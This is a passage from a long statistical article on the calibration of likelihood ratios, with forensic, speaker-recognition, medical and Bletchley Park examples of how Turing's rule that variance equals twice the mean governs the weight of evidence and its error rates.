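| 8 | 2,981 | 55 | 99.97% | 98.2% |

The system's reported ratios do not behave like true likelihood ratios. A true ratio reaches 55 in at most 1/55 of H2 cases, or 1.8 per cent, but this system reports 55 or more in 2.3 per cent of them. Its reported ratios also average 55 when H2 is true, whereas true ratios would average 1.

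The effect on decisions depends on the initial odds. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, explain that to make the fewest errors, a user should accept H1 when the likelihood ratio exceeds the initial odds against it. At even odds, the user accepts H1 whenever the LLR is positive. Doubling an LLR doesn't change its sign, so the overconfident system leads to the same decisions as a calibrated one, and both are wrong 15.9 per cent of the time.

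If the initial odds are 55 to 1 against H1, the user should accept H1 only when the true LLR is above 4. Because the overconfident system doubles the LLR it reports, the user accepts H1 whenever the true LLR is above 2, and is wrong in 3.1 per cent of cases. This is worse than rejecting H1 every time without looking at the evidence, which would be wrong in 1.8 per cent of cases. A calibrated system would be wrong in 1.6 per cent.

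Brümmer and colleagues proved that, with perfect calibration, the error rate never exceeds either the smaller of the two hypotheses' initial probabilities or the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. They also tested a standard speaker verifier on three collections of recordings. On one collection of very clean speech, its equal error rate was only about 0.1 per cent. But the clean speech had shifted the scores away from those used for calibration, and the verifier's actual error rate was far above both limits.

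Hannig and Iyer found severe overconfidence in a published system for comparing car paint. The data came from 36 cars, with three measurements of each paint sample. The system calculated a likelihood ratio for each of seven chemical measurements and multiplied the seven together, which counts some evidence more than once if the measurements are related. It separated the cases well, giving a same-car comparison a higher ratio than a different-car comparison about 98 per cent of the time. Yet for a reported ratio of 12,000, Hannig and Iyer estimated with 95 per cent confidence that the system was overstating the evidence by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. The correct ratio might therefore be anywhere from 12 to 1 in favour of the same car to about 8 to 1 against it.

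### Where the errors come from

Wrong assumptions about distributions and a lack of data are common causes of poor calibration. Morrison (2021), in *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics*, notes that a simple model will be well calibrated without further adjustment if its assumptions hold and there is plenty of data for the number of values to be estimated. Forensic models often have many values to be estimated from few samples.

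In glass comparison, for example, the usual model assumes that the average composition of a panel is normally distributed across panels, and that repeated measurements of one panel are normally distributed around its average. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, used measurements of 18 elements, taken twice from each of 351 panels. With 18 elements, the model has 171 variances and covariances to estimate from these data for the differences between panels, and another 171 for the repeated measurements. The repeated measurements looked fairly close to normal, but the panel averages did not.

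A text can provide less independent evidence than its length suggests. LambdaG, a method for deciding whether one person wrote two texts, produces scores in the form of LLRs. Barlow and colleagues designed corrections for it because its scores can overstate the evidence when texts are long or highly repetitive.

### Calibration without discrimination

A system that always reports an LLR of 0 is perfectly calibrated. It reports 0 with probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio of the report is 1, and ln 1 = 0. But the system is useless, since it never changes anybody's odds. Similarly, a forecaster who gives the yearly frequency of rain as the forecast for every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

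Discrimination is how well a system separates H1 cases from H2 cases. Doubling every LLR, or applying any other strictly increasing transformation, keeps the cases in the same order. Each threshold on the old scale has a matching threshold on the new one, with the same misses and false alarms. The doubled LLRs therefore have the same equal error rate as the true LLRs, 15.9 per cent. The laboratory with the wrong model of the loaded die also loses no discrimination, because its reported factor still rises with every extra six.

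If higher scores always mean stronger evidence for H1, exactly one increasing transformation of the scores is calibrated. It replaces each score with the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under H1 to its probability under H2, because relabelling the scores doesn't change those probabilities. If some higher scores are weaker evidence for H1 than some lower ones, no increasing transformation can be calibrated, because it would keep the scores in the wrong order.

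Bad calibration is easier to fix than bad discrimination. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* makes this point about systems that are poorly calibrated but still discriminate, since we can use test cases to measure how strongly each score supports one hypothesis over the other. Relabelling the scores can't help a system that always reports 0, because its output is the same whichever hypothesis is true.

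Vergeer thinks that correcting a forensic likelihood ratio takes away its usual interpretation. Before correction, the ratio compares the similarity of the two samples with how typical such a sample is in the population. Afterwards, it is the likelihood ratio of the system's output, not of the measurements. This matters to an expert who has to explain the number, but the corrected value can still be a true likelihood ratio for the output. A juror who updates the odds with such a value will not be misled, though a better model of the measurements might have provided stronger evidence.

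### Two conditions in one pool

A system can be calibrated for a mixed collection of cases but miscalibrated for each kind of case in it. Suppose a voice-comparison system reports only two likelihood ratios, 3 and 7/9. H1 is that the same person is speaking in both recordings. Half the recordings are clear and half are noisy, and the table shows the results for 1,000 same-speaker and 1,000 different-speaker comparisons of each kind.

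| Recordings | Reported ratio | Same speaker | Different speakers | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| Noisy | 3 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| All | 3 | 600 | 200 | 3 |
| Clear | 0.78 | 600 | 900 | 0.67 |
| Noisy | 0.78 | 800 | 900 | 0.89 |
| All | 0.78 | 1,400 | 1,800 | 0.78 |

Both reports are exactly right for the whole collection, but the system understates the evidence from clear recordings and overstates the evidence from noisy ones. Morrison (2025), in a commentary on two methods of turning examiners' conclusions into likelihood ratios, explains that calibrated ratios should be closer to 1 in harder conditions. This system can't make that adjustment because it reports the same two numbers for every recording.

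The ratios 3 and 2 are both correct, but for different evidence. Someone who knows only that the system reported 3 should multiply the odds by 3, but someone who also knows that the recording was noisy should multiply them by 2. Noisy recordings are equally common under both hypotheses, so the noise alone is not evidence for either, but it changes how strongly the report supports the same-speaker hypothesis. In a trial, the judge and jury may well have heard the recording. If their initial odds were 2 to 5 that the speaker was the same, multiplying by the reported 3 would give odds of 6 to 5, while the correct odds are 4 to 5.

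The pooled calibration also depends on the proportion of noisy recordings. If three quarters of the recordings were noisy, a reported log-likelihood ratio of 3 would correspond to an actual one of only 2.5. So a system can become overconfident when its users start sending it worse recordings, even if its software doesn't change.

If a log-likelihood ratio is calibrated in each condition separately, it is also calibrated for any mixture of the conditions, provided the mixture is the same under H1 and H2. For example, if f1(l) = e^l × f2(l) holds for clear recordings and for noisy ones, it holds for a mixture of the two, because we can take a weighted sum of the two equations, as in the proof of idempotence. If noisy recordings were more common when the speakers were the same, the noise would itself be evidence, and we would have to add its weight to l.

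A system that took the noise into account would report 4 or 0.67 for clear recordings and 2 or 0.89 for noisy ones. Its average weight of evidence in same-speaker cases would be 0.77 decibans, compared with 0.67 for the pooled reports.

Ferrer and colleagues built a speaker verifier that estimates the conditions from the recordings and uses them, together with the length of the speech, to convert each score into an LLR. On recordings from collections that they had not used for training, it was consistently better calibrated than the standard method, sometimes dramatically, and discriminated better. Brümmer and colleagues found that it was much better calibrated on the very clean speech on which the standard verifier had failed. However, they had trained the new system on more diverse data, so its design may not explain all of the improvement.

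### Calibrated for which cases?

H1 is either true or false in a single case, so we can't observe how often it is true there. "Calibrated in this case" can only mean calibrated among similar cases, and someone has to decide which similarities count. We could divide the noisy recordings by length of speech, then by language, then by microphone. Each division might change the evidential weight of a report of 3, and would leave fewer test cases for measuring it. If we kept dividing, we would eventually be left with only the case in court, where we don't know whether H1 is true.

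Hannig and Iyer studied a fingerprint system by combining comparisons with different numbers of minutiae, the points where ridges end or divide. They found that the system overstated the evidence for reported ratios between 1/100 and 10,000. This overstatement is an average over all the comparisons, and the system discriminated better when more minutiae were visible, so the average may not be the right correction for a mark with only a few.

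When the evidence is a person's judgement, the examiner is one of the conditions. The methods that Morrison criticised in 2025 pool many examiners' answers on test comparisons. They calculate, for example, how much more often examiners conclude "identification" when two cartridge cases come from the same gun than when they come from different guns. One examiner may be much better or worse than the average, so the pooled ratio may be wrong for the examiner in the case. Morrison thinks the data should come from that examiner, working under conditions like those of the case.

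Few examiners have done enough tests for this. Morrison proposes starting with the results of many other examiners and updating them with the individual examiner's results on blind tests, which look like ordinary casework. The reports would at first reflect average performance and gradually come to reflect the individual's. The tests need to be blind because examiners may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Morrison cites a study in which firearms examiners answered "inconclusive" substantially more often when they realised that an item was a test.

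Testing cannot show that someone has chosen the wrong set of cases. Morrison argued in 2021 that this choice is "pre-empirical", since a laboratory that selects its calibration data by a mistaken criterion will normally select its test data by the same one. If the laboratory with the voice-comparison system treated clear and noisy recordings as interchangeable, it would test the system on the mixture and find that a reported log-likelihood ratio of 3 was correct. Testing a million more recordings from the same mixture would only make the laboratory more confident in that result, but the correct value for a noisy recording with a report of 3 would still be 2.

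## The normal case: variance equal to twice the mean

If a calibrated log-likelihood ratio (LLR), measured in nats, is normally distributed under H1 with mean m, it is also normally distributed under H2, with mean -m, and its variance is 2m under both hypotheses. For example, the true LLR of the measurement that the doubling system misreported was normally distributed with mean 2 under H1 and -2 under H2, so its variance had to be 4 under both.

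Turing found this relationship in 1940 or 1941. Once we know how strong such evidence is on average, we can calculate how much it varies and how often it favours the wrong hypothesis.

### Completing the square

Let f1 be a normal density with mean m and variance s². Idempotence gives the density under H2:

f2(l) = e^(-l) × f1(l)

A normal density is a constant times e raised to the power -(l - m)²/(2s²). Multiplying it by e^(-l) changes only the exponent, which becomes

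-(l - m)²/(2s²) - l = -[l² - 2(m - s²)l + m²]/(2s²)

The first two terms in the square brackets are the start of the square of l - (m - s²). Completing that square gives

-[l - (m - s²)]²/(2s²) + (s²/2 - m)

The first part is the exponent of a normal density with mean m - s² and the same variance as before. The second part does not contain l, so it multiplies the whole density by the constant e^(s²/2 - m). The total probability under H2 must be 1, and a normal density already has a total of 1, so the constant must be 1 too. That requires

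s² = 2m

and the mean under H2 is m - s² = m - 2m = -m.

Good's moment identity leads to the same equation. The constant e^(s²/2 - m) is the average of 1/LR when H1 is true, and the identity requires this average to be 1.

The doubled LLRs fail this requirement. They are normal with means of 4 and -4 under the two hypotheses, but their variance is 16 under both and should be 8. In general, multiplying calibrated normal LLRs by c multiplies their mean by c and their variance by c², so the variance becomes 2c times the mean.

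### Why one number is enough

Two normal curves take four numbers to describe, a mean and a variance for each. Calibration leaves only one of the four free, because at every value l the H1 curve must be e^l times as high as the H2 curve. The logarithm of the ratio of their heights, plotted against l, must therefore be a straight line through zero with a slope of 1.

If the curves had different variances, the logarithm of their ratio would contain a term in l². With a common variance s², it is a straight line that crosses zero halfway between the two means, and its slope is the distance between the means divided by s². Calibration requires this line to pass through the origin with slope 1, so the means must be m and −m, and the distance between them, 2m, must equal the variance.

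In *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios* (2024), Morrison draws two normal curves with means of 4.5 and -4.5 and a standard deviation of 3. An LLR of 3 is 1.5 below the first mean and 7.5 above the second, so the curves' heights there are e^(-0.125) and e^(-3.125) times their common peak. The ratio of the heights is e³, and its natural logarithm equals the original LLR of 3.

Adding independent evidence keeps the variance at twice the mean, because means and variances both add. A test with a mean of 1 nat and an independent test with a mean of 2 together have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2 + 4 = 6. Noé and colleagues note that when the mean is zero, both curves shrink to a single spike at zero, which describes a system that always reports 0.

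In general the mean is not enough to judge an experiment. Good warned that the designer should consider the whole distribution of the weight of evidence, especially its variance. Suppose one in 10 H1 cases and one in 10,000 H2 cases have a marker. When H1 is true, looking for the marker gives 0.60 nats on average, and a tenth of the time it gives a factor of 1,000. A test with normally distributed weights and the same average would reach a factor of 1,000 in fewer than one in 100 million H1 cases.

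Between two normal tests, however, the one with the larger mean is better for every purpose, because it detects more of the H1 cases at any false-alarm rate.

### What the mean determines

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. The other standard measures of a test then follow from m.

The expected weight of evidence is m by definition, and in the normal case it is exactly the same for either hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. For the die, the two averages differed slightly, at 0.082 and 0.070 nats a throw.

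The separation, which detection theorists write as d', is the distance between the means in standard deviations:

d' = 2m/√(2m) = √(2m)

The separation between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is the same number as the standard deviation. It grows with the square root of m, so doubling the separation takes four times as much evidence.

The equal error rate is the error rate at a threshold of zero, because the two curves are mirror images of each other. An H1 case falls below zero if it is at least m below its mean, or m/√(2m) standard deviations, so

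equal error rate = Φ(-√(m/2))

The last measure comes from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of H1 cases above a threshold against the share of H2 cases above it as the threshold moves. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen H1 case has a higher LLR than a randomly chosen H2 case. The difference between two such LLRs has mean 2m and variance 4m, and therefore a standard deviation of 2√m. It is positive with probability

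area under the ROC curve = Φ(√m)

| Mean m (nats) | Mean (decibans) | Separation d' | Equal error rate | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.00 | 30.9% | 0.760 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 1.41 | 24.0% | 0.841 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 2.00 | 15.9% | 0.921 |
| 3.68 | 16 | 2.71 | 8.7% | 0.973 |
| 4.5 | 19.5 | 3.00 | 6.7% | 0.983 |
| 8 | 34.7 | 4.00 | 2.3% | 0.998 |

The error rate can be high even when the evidence is good on average. An equal error rate of 1 per cent requires a mean of 10.8 nats, or 47 decibans, which is a factor of about 50,000. In the die example, a throw gives about 0.33 decibans on average over the two hypotheses, so 47 decibans takes about 142 throws, which agrees with the roughly 140 needed by a test of fixed length.

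Van Leeuwen and Brümmer also solved for the mean in terms of the equal error rate E, which gives 2 × [Φ⁻¹(E)]², where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. They tested a speaker-recognition system on 25 lists of comparisons, with speech lasting from 5 seconds to a full side of a telephone conversation. Its equal error rate ranged from 2.9 to 26 per cent. If the LLRs were calibrated and normal, the average weight of evidence in a same-speaker comparison would be 7.2 nats (31 decibans) at the lowest error rate and 0.83 nats (3.6 decibans) at the highest.

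The mean also determines the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), an average penalty on reported LLRs. Morrison gives values of 0.85, 0.52, 0.24 and 0.09 for standard deviations of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In general, very different sets of LLRs can have the same Cllr, but for calibrated normal LLRs each value corresponds to a single pair of curves.

### A small gain in area can be a large gain in evidence

Medical researchers often judge a diagnostic test by the area under the ROC curve, also called the C-statistic. The area can't exceed 1, so equal additions of evidence raise it by less and less. The tutorial for wevid illustrates this with a biomarker that supplies 1 bit of evidence on average (a bit is 0.69 nats, or 3 decibans). Used alone, it raises the area from 0.5, the value for guessing, to 0.80. If age and other known factors already supply 2 bits, the same biomarker raises the area only from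 0.88 to 0.925.

The second gain looks minor. According to the tutorial, such figures have led people to believe, mistakenly, that a test with an area of 0.9 or more cannot be usefully improved. We can use the normal curves to check what the biomarker does for patients. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people screened have the disease and doctors investigate anyone whose risk reaches 5 per cent. The odds must then rise from 1/99 to 1/19, a factor of 5.2, or 1.65 nats.

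With the known factors alone, the mean is 1.39 nats and the standard deviation is 1.67, and 44 per cent of people with the disease pass the threshold. Adding the biomarker raises the mean to 2.08 and the standard deviation to 2.04, and 58 per cent pass. The share of healthy people whom doctors investigate stays at about 3.4 per cent. So an increase of 0.045 in the area corresponds to finding 14 more of every 100 people with the disease.

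### Three times the square root

In decibans, the standard deviation is √(8.69 × mean), or 2.95 times the square root of the mean. Good rounded the factor to 3. A mean of 4 decibans therefore gives a standard deviation of about 6, and a mean of 9 gives one of about 9.

In Turing's problem at Bletchley Park, counting single matches over a full overlap of 200 letters gave a correct alignment 4.2 decibans on average, and the rule gives a standard deviation of 6.0. The exact standard deviation, from the two column weights, is about 6.5, because the total is only roughly normal. The evidence was too weak on average, and it varied so much that about a quarter of correct alignments would have scored below zero.

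The example in Good's 1985 survey has much stronger evidence, with a mean of 16 decibans in favour of the true hypothesis, a factor of 40. The standard deviation is 3 × √16 = 12 decibans. Since the weight is normally distributed, it has about a 1 in 6 chance of being more than one standard deviation above its mean, which is 28 decibans or a factor of about 630. It has the same chance of being more than one standard deviation below, which is 4 decibans or a factor of 2.5. Two laboratories that ran the same experiment on the same true hypothesis could report factors this far apart without either making a mistake.

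The evidence may also favour the wrong hypothesis. A factor of more than 100 against the truth means a weight below -20 decibans, which is 36 decibans, or three standard deviations, below the mean. Good put the chance of this at about 1 in 740, using a standard deviation rounded up to 12. The unrounded value of 11.8 gives about 1 in 885. The weight is below zero, favouring the wrong hypothesis by some amount, about one time in 11.

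The average factors are even less typical. If H1 is true, half of all experiments give a factor above 40, but the average factor is e^(2m), which is 40², or about 1,600. If H2 is true, the typical factor in favour of H1 is 1/40, but the average is 1, by Turing's theorem. Half of that average comes from the roughly 1 in 300 experiments that give a factor of 40 or more for the false hypothesis.

Good returned to the result several times, with growing alarm. In his 1979 note he called the variance "disconcertingly large" in radar, and said the same was true in Banburismus. In 1985 he hoped that the defence departments of every country with an atom bomb knew how often a detector could raise a false alarm. In a 2003 paper he called the theorem "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics", because it shows how easily evidence can mislead, and a false alarm could lead to a war.

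His alarm is reasonable if people treat the average weight as a guarantee. But a calibrated weight already accounts for the scatter. Someone who gets a weight of 4 decibans from Good's experiment should multiply the odds by 2.5, without adjusting for the experiment's average of 16. The theorem matters mainly to the person planning the experiment, who should expect many repetitions to give disappointing or misleading results.

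### The greatest chance of strong misleading evidence

With normal weights, the chance of a likelihood ratio of k or more for a false hypothesis has a much lower limit than the general 1/k. If H2 is true, the LLR has mean -m and standard deviation √(2m), so the chance that it reaches ln k is

Φ(-(m + ln k)/√(2m))

Writing s for √(2m) turns the number that follows the minus sign into

s/2 + (ln k)/s

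The chance of misleading evidence is greatest where this number is smallest. Its first term rises with s and its second falls, and their product is always (ln k)/2. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have their smallest sum when they are equal, so s/2 = (ln k)/s, which gives s² = 2 ln k and m = ln k. Each term is then half of √(2 ln k), and the greatest possible chance is

Φ(-√(2 ln k))

Royall derived this limit, taking ratios of 8 and 32 as his benchmarks.

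| Likelihood ratio k | Mean weight at which the risk is greatest (decibans) | Greatest chance, normal weights | General limit 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.0 | 2.1% | 12.5% |
| 32 | 15.1 | 0.42% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.12% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.010% | 0.1% |

The risk is greatest for a medium-sized experiment, one that would typically give a factor of exactly k if H1 were true. For k = 8 this means a mean of 2.08 nats, where the chance is 2.1 per cent. With a mean of 0.5, the weights are rarely far enough from zero to reach a factor of 8, and the chance is 0.5 per cent. With a mean of 8, the weights vary widely but around a value far below zero, and the chance is 0.6 per cent. The chance therefore rises from nearly zero and then falls as the experimenter collects more data, and statisticians call this curve the bump function.

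The limit is exact only when the weight of evidence is normally distributed. Twenty-seven throws of a die provide about 9 decibans on average, the amount at which a misleading factor of 8 or more is most likely in the normal case. When the die is fair, 2.6 per cent of such runs give a factor of 8 or more in favour of the loaded die, slightly more than the normal limit allows.

It also applies only to someone who looks at the evidence once, after collecting an amount fixed in advance. An experimenter who watches the total continuously has many more opportunities to see it at a high point. If normal evidence accumulates smoothly under H2, the chance that the factor ever reaches k is exactly 1/k. For k = 8 that is 12.5 per cent, six times Royall's figure.

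### Turing, radar and speaker recognition

Turing reached the result while evaluating Banburismus in advance, by assuming that the weight of evidence for a correct alignment was normally distributed. The work was secret, so others published the result first.

In their work on radar, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) showed that the likelihood-ratio receiver is the best one under every definition of "best" in use at the time. Their paper, *The theory of signal detectability*, worked out seven special cases, all with normally distributed noise, and recommended ROC curves for comparing receivers. *Statistical Decision Theory* notes that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were developing similar ideas at about the same time.

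The simplest radar problem shows where m comes from. Suppose the receiver samples the voltage many times, the noise in each sample is independent and normal with variance v, and any signal adds a known amount a, which can vary from sample to sample. A sample's means under the two hypotheses are a apart, so its expected weight of evidence is a²/(2v). (The measurement at the start of this section has means 2 apart and a variance of 1, which gives 2²/2 = 2.) The weights of the samples add, so m is the sum of all the a² divided by 2v, and that sum measures the signal's energy. Doubling the signal's strength quadruples its energy, so if the weaker signal gives m = 1, the stronger one gives m = 4 and cuts the equal error rate from 24 to 7.9 per cent. Peterson and colleagues described how varying the signal's power generates a family of ROC curves.

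Good was not quite consistent about who published first. In 1979 he cited a 1955 paper by Birdsall alone, and in 1985 and 2003 he cited the 1954 paper by all three. The later credit is right, because Morrison finds the result in two sections of the 1954 paper. He also finds it in a 1973 work by Birdsall.

Good published a version for approximately normal weights in 1961. In 1968 he and Geoffrey Toulmin published an identity that links the distributions of the weight under the two hypotheses and implies both the normal result and Turing's theorem on averages. His 1985 survey gives a short proof that, like the one above, starts from idempotence.

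van Leeuwen and Brümmer proved the result again in 2013 for speaker recognition. They started from the different-speaker scores and derived the same-speaker ones. Engineers in that field had noticed that plots of misses against false alarms came out nearly straight when they scaled the axes for normal distributions, so it was natural to ask what calibration would require of normal scores. Their answer connected the theorem to the equal error rate, which the engineers were already measuring.

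Ronald Meester and Klaas Slooten discussed the theorem in 2021 in the context of forensic identification. Noé and colleagues gave another proof in 2025.

They also extended the theorem to any number of hypotheses. If their vector of log-ratios is normally distributed under one hypothesis, it is normally distributed under every other, with the same variances and covariances. The original theorem still holds for each pair, so the log-ratio between any two hypotheses has a variance equal to twice its mean when the hypothesis in the numerator is true. Three dice with normally distributed weights of evidence would need three numbers, one for how far apart each pair is, instead of the one number needed for two dice.

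## When weights of evidence are normal and when they are not

The variance is twice the mean only for calibrated log-likelihood ratios that are exactly normal. They are exactly normal when the measurements behind them are normal and have the same variance under both hypotheses. The sum of many small pieces of evidence is also roughly normal, mostly near the centre of its distribution. Many real systems meet neither condition.

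### Normal measurements with equal spread

Suppose that a blood marker is normally distributed with a mean of 14 in people who have a disease (H1) and 11 in people who don't (H2). Its standard deviation is 2 in both groups. The logarithm of a normal density at x is a constant minus (x - mean)²/(2 × variance), so

LLR = (x - 11)²/8 - (x - 14)²/8 = 0.75 × (x - 12.5)

Because the two curves have the same spread, the constants and the x² terms cancel, leaving the LLR as a linear function of x, so it is normal whenever x is. A reading of 12.5 gives an LLR of 0, and a reading of 17 gives 3.4 nats, a likelihood ratio of 29. In people with the disease, the LLR has a mean of 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 and a variance of 0.75² × 4 = 2.25, twice the mean. As in the radar problem, the mean m is half the squared distance between the means of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, which here is 1.5²/2.

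With several measurements, the LLR is still linear and normal if the variances and correlations are the same under both hypotheses. Noé and colleagues show that m is then half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two sets of means are in standard deviations, allowing for correlation. If two independent measurements have means that each differ by one standard deviation between the hypotheses, the squared distance is 2 and m is 1. If their correlation is 0.5 and both means are higher under H1, m falls to 0.67 because the second measurement partly repeats the first. If one mean is higher and the other lower under H1, m rises to 2 because positively correlated measurements are less likely than independent ones to move in opposite directions by chance.

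Exactly normal weights of evidence are easiest to find where someone chooses the noise. Suppose a statistical office adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 10 to a published count, to hide from outsiders whether any particular person is in it. Including the person raises the count by 1, or 0.1 standard deviations. If the person is included, the LLR for inclusion is therefore normal, with a mean of 0.005 nats and a standard deviation of 0.1. Privacy researchers call this LLR the privacy loss. It exceeds 0.3 nats, a likelihood ratio of 1.35, about once in 630 publications.

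### Unequal spread

If the variances differ, the x² terms do not cancel. Let a measurement have a mean of 0 under both hypotheses, with a standard deviation of 2 under H1 and 1 under H2. Then

LLR = x²/2 - x²/8 - ln 2 = 0.375x² - 0.693

Readings far from zero in either direction favour H1. The strongest evidence for H2 is a reading of exactly zero, which favours it by only a factor of 2. The LLR therefore can't fall below -0.693, so it is not normal, but it is still calibrated because it is computed from the correct probabilities. Its variance is 5.6 times its mean when H1 is true and 0.88 times the absolute value of its mean when H2 is true.

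Estimating two variances takes more data than estimating one, so a false assumption of equal variances can work better when data are scarce. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) compared methods for detecting whether a record was used to train a machine-learning model. The attacker trains "shadow" models, about half of them on data that include the record, and measures how confidently each one predicts the record's correct label. The most flexible method fits a normal curve with its own variance to each half, which gives a quadratic LLR. Differences in variance carry strong evidence here. But with 8 shadow models, each variance is estimated from about four values, and simpler methods generally identified more of the training records correctly at low false-alarm rates. With 254 shadow models, the flexible method generally did better.

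Speaker verification is a case where even a perfect model gives a quadratic LLR, as Cumani (2021), in *On the distribution of speaker verification scores*, showed. The standard model describes each recording by a list of numbers. Each number is the sum of a part that belongs to the speaker and a part that belongs to the recording, both normal. Two recordings of one person share the speaker's part, so they are correlated, while recordings of different people are independent. The means are the same in both cases, so all the evidence comes from the correlation. With one number per recording, and a variance of 1 for each part, the LLR for "same speaker" is

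LLR = 0.144 + (x1 + x2)²/24 - (x1 - x2)²/8

Two recordings that are both average (0 and 0) give a factor of only 1.15. Two that are unusual in the same way (3 and 3) give 5.2, and two that are unusual in opposite ways (3 and -3) give a factor of 78 against.

For same-speaker pairs, this LLR has a symmetric distribution with heavier tails than a normal curve, and its variance is 1.74 times its mean. For different speakers, the distribution has a longer tail on the left, and the ratio is 2.93. Adding more numbers of the same kind brings the centre of the distribution closer to normal but leaves both ratios unchanged, because means and variances both add.

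### Many small pieces

In his 1965 list, Good credits Turing with observing that when evidence arrives in many small independent pieces, its total weight is roughly normal, whichever hypothesis is true. This follows from the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution if none of them dominates. Turing's fellowship thesis at King's College, Cambridge, was about the theorem. Good says Turing left it unpublished because he found that William Feller had already done the work in 1935.

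The two-to-one rule needs each piece of evidence to have a small weight, as well as a total that looks normal. If l is the weight of one piece, then by Turing's theorem on averages, e^l averages 1 when H2 is true. When l is small, e^l is close to 1 + l + l²/2, so the average of l must be close to minus half the average of l². The average of l² is then almost the same as the variance, so the variance is about twice the size of the mean. When l is larger, the terms in l³ and beyond are too large to ignore, and this approximation fails.

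For one throw of the usual die, the variance of the weight of evidence is 2.27 times the size of its mean if the die is loaded and 1.66 times if it is fair. Making the loading milder changes these ratios, but throwing the die more often does not.

| Chance of a six with the loaded die | Mean per throw, loaded (nats) | Variance / mean, loaded | Variance / size of mean, fair | Throws for a mean of 2 nats, loaded |
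|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0823 | 2.27 | 1.66 | 24 |
| 1/4 | 0.0223 | 2.19 | 1.79 | 90 |
| 1/5 | 0.0038 | 2.09 | 1.90 | 525 |
| 0.17 | 0.00004 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 50,000 |

A small average weight of evidence is not enough for normality either. When the codebreakers compared two correctly aligned messages, a column of letters gave only 0.005 nats on average. But a match gave 0.42 nats, and the ratio of variance to mean was 2.27, the same as for the die.

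The difference from a normal distribution matters most in the tails. After 100 throws of a fair die, the total has a mean of -7.04 nats and a variance of 11.7, and it looks normal near its centre. But a normal variable with this mean and variance would give an average factor of e^(-7.04 + 11.7/2), or about 0.30, whereas Turing's theorem requires 1. After 1,000 throws the figure would be about 0.000005, so more throws improve the approximation near the centre but make it worse for calculating the average factor. The normal approximation underestimates the contribution of rare runs with many sixes. For example, 1 in 1,500 runs of 100 throws has 30 or more sixes, but the normal curve predicts only 1 in 3,500.

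Medical predictions often combine many weak signs, so their weights of evidence may be close to normal. McKeigue argues in *Quantifying predictive performance using the distributions of weight of evidence* that with many independent predictors of small effect, the mean weight is enough to describe how a test will sort patients. One example predicts diabetes in 768 Pima Native American women, 268 of whom had the disease. The weights averaged 1.39 bits in women with diabetes and -1.28 bits in the others. If the weights were normal, the average size of these two means, 1.335 bits, would imply an area under the ROC curve of 0.832. The observed area was 0.838, which agrees well, though a single area gives little information about the tails.

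A single strong predictor can produce weights that are not normally distributed. For example, the stool test used to screen for bowel cancer reads zero for many people. All of them get the same weight, about -3 bits, so the distribution has a spike there and no single normal curve fits it.

### False alarms when the weights are only roughly normal

In 1961 Good extended Turing's result to weights that are normal only near their mean. Suppose that under H1 the weight has mean m and variance s², which need not be 2m. Completing the square, as in the exact case, gives a normal curve under H2 times the constant e^(s²/2 - m), which must be 1 if the H1 curve is right everywhere. Good trusted that curve only near m, so he kept the constant. If a detector raises the alarm whenever the weight exceeds a threshold t close to m, then

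false-alarm probability ≈ e^(s²/2 - m) × Ψ(s + (t - m)/s)

where Ψ(z) = 1 - Φ(z), the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. R. B. Dawson found the formula independently.

The formula works well on the die. Suppose an inspector declares a die loaded after 33 or more sixes in 100 throws, where 33 is about the average for a loaded die. The exact chance of a false alarm with a fair die is 1 in 20,100. Good's formula, with the threshold set halfway between the weights of 32 and 33 sixes, gives 1 in 19,400. A normal curve fitted to the fair die's own mean and variance gives 1 in 93,000, because the threshold is far out in its tail. Good's formula starts from the loaded die, for which 33 sixes is an ordinary result, and uses idempotence to convert the result to the fair die.

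Good warned that false-alarm rates could be "even more disturbing" than under strict normality. For example, if the weight for a real signal has a mean of 8 nats, strict normality requires a standard deviation of 4. A threshold one standard deviation below the mean then detects 84 per cent of signals and gives a false alarm in 0.13 per cent of cases without a signal. If the standard deviation is actually 5, a threshold with the same detection rate gives false alarms in 0.28 per cent of those cases. Thresholds two standard deviations below the mean detect 98 per cent of signals, with a false-alarm rate of 2.3 per cent when the standard deviation is 4 and 12 per cent when it is 5.

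### Other calibrated shapes

Calibration alone does not require the weights to be normal. The weight l can have any distribution under H2 for which e^l averages 1, because multiplying that distribution by e^l gives the matching distribution under H1.

van Leeuwen and Brümmer pointed out that a mixture of normal curves is calibrated if each component obeys the two-to-one rule. Suppose that half of a system's recordings are clear, with m = 8, and half are noisy, with m = 0.5. The overall mean is 4.25. The variance is the average variance of the two kinds, 8.5, plus the variance of their means, 14.1, which makes 22.6, or 5.3 times the mean. Mixing conditions in this way always pushes the ratio above 2. The equal error rate of the mixture is 16.6 per cent, while a single normal pair with the same mean would have 7.2 per cent. The mean weight no longer determines how often the system errs.

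The other example is a pair of gamma distributions for the likelihood ratio r itself. A gamma distribution covers positive numbers and has a density proportional to r^(a-1) × e^(-br), with a and b positive. Multiplying this density by r raises the power by one, which gives another gamma distribution. The average ratio under H2 must be 1, which requires b = a.

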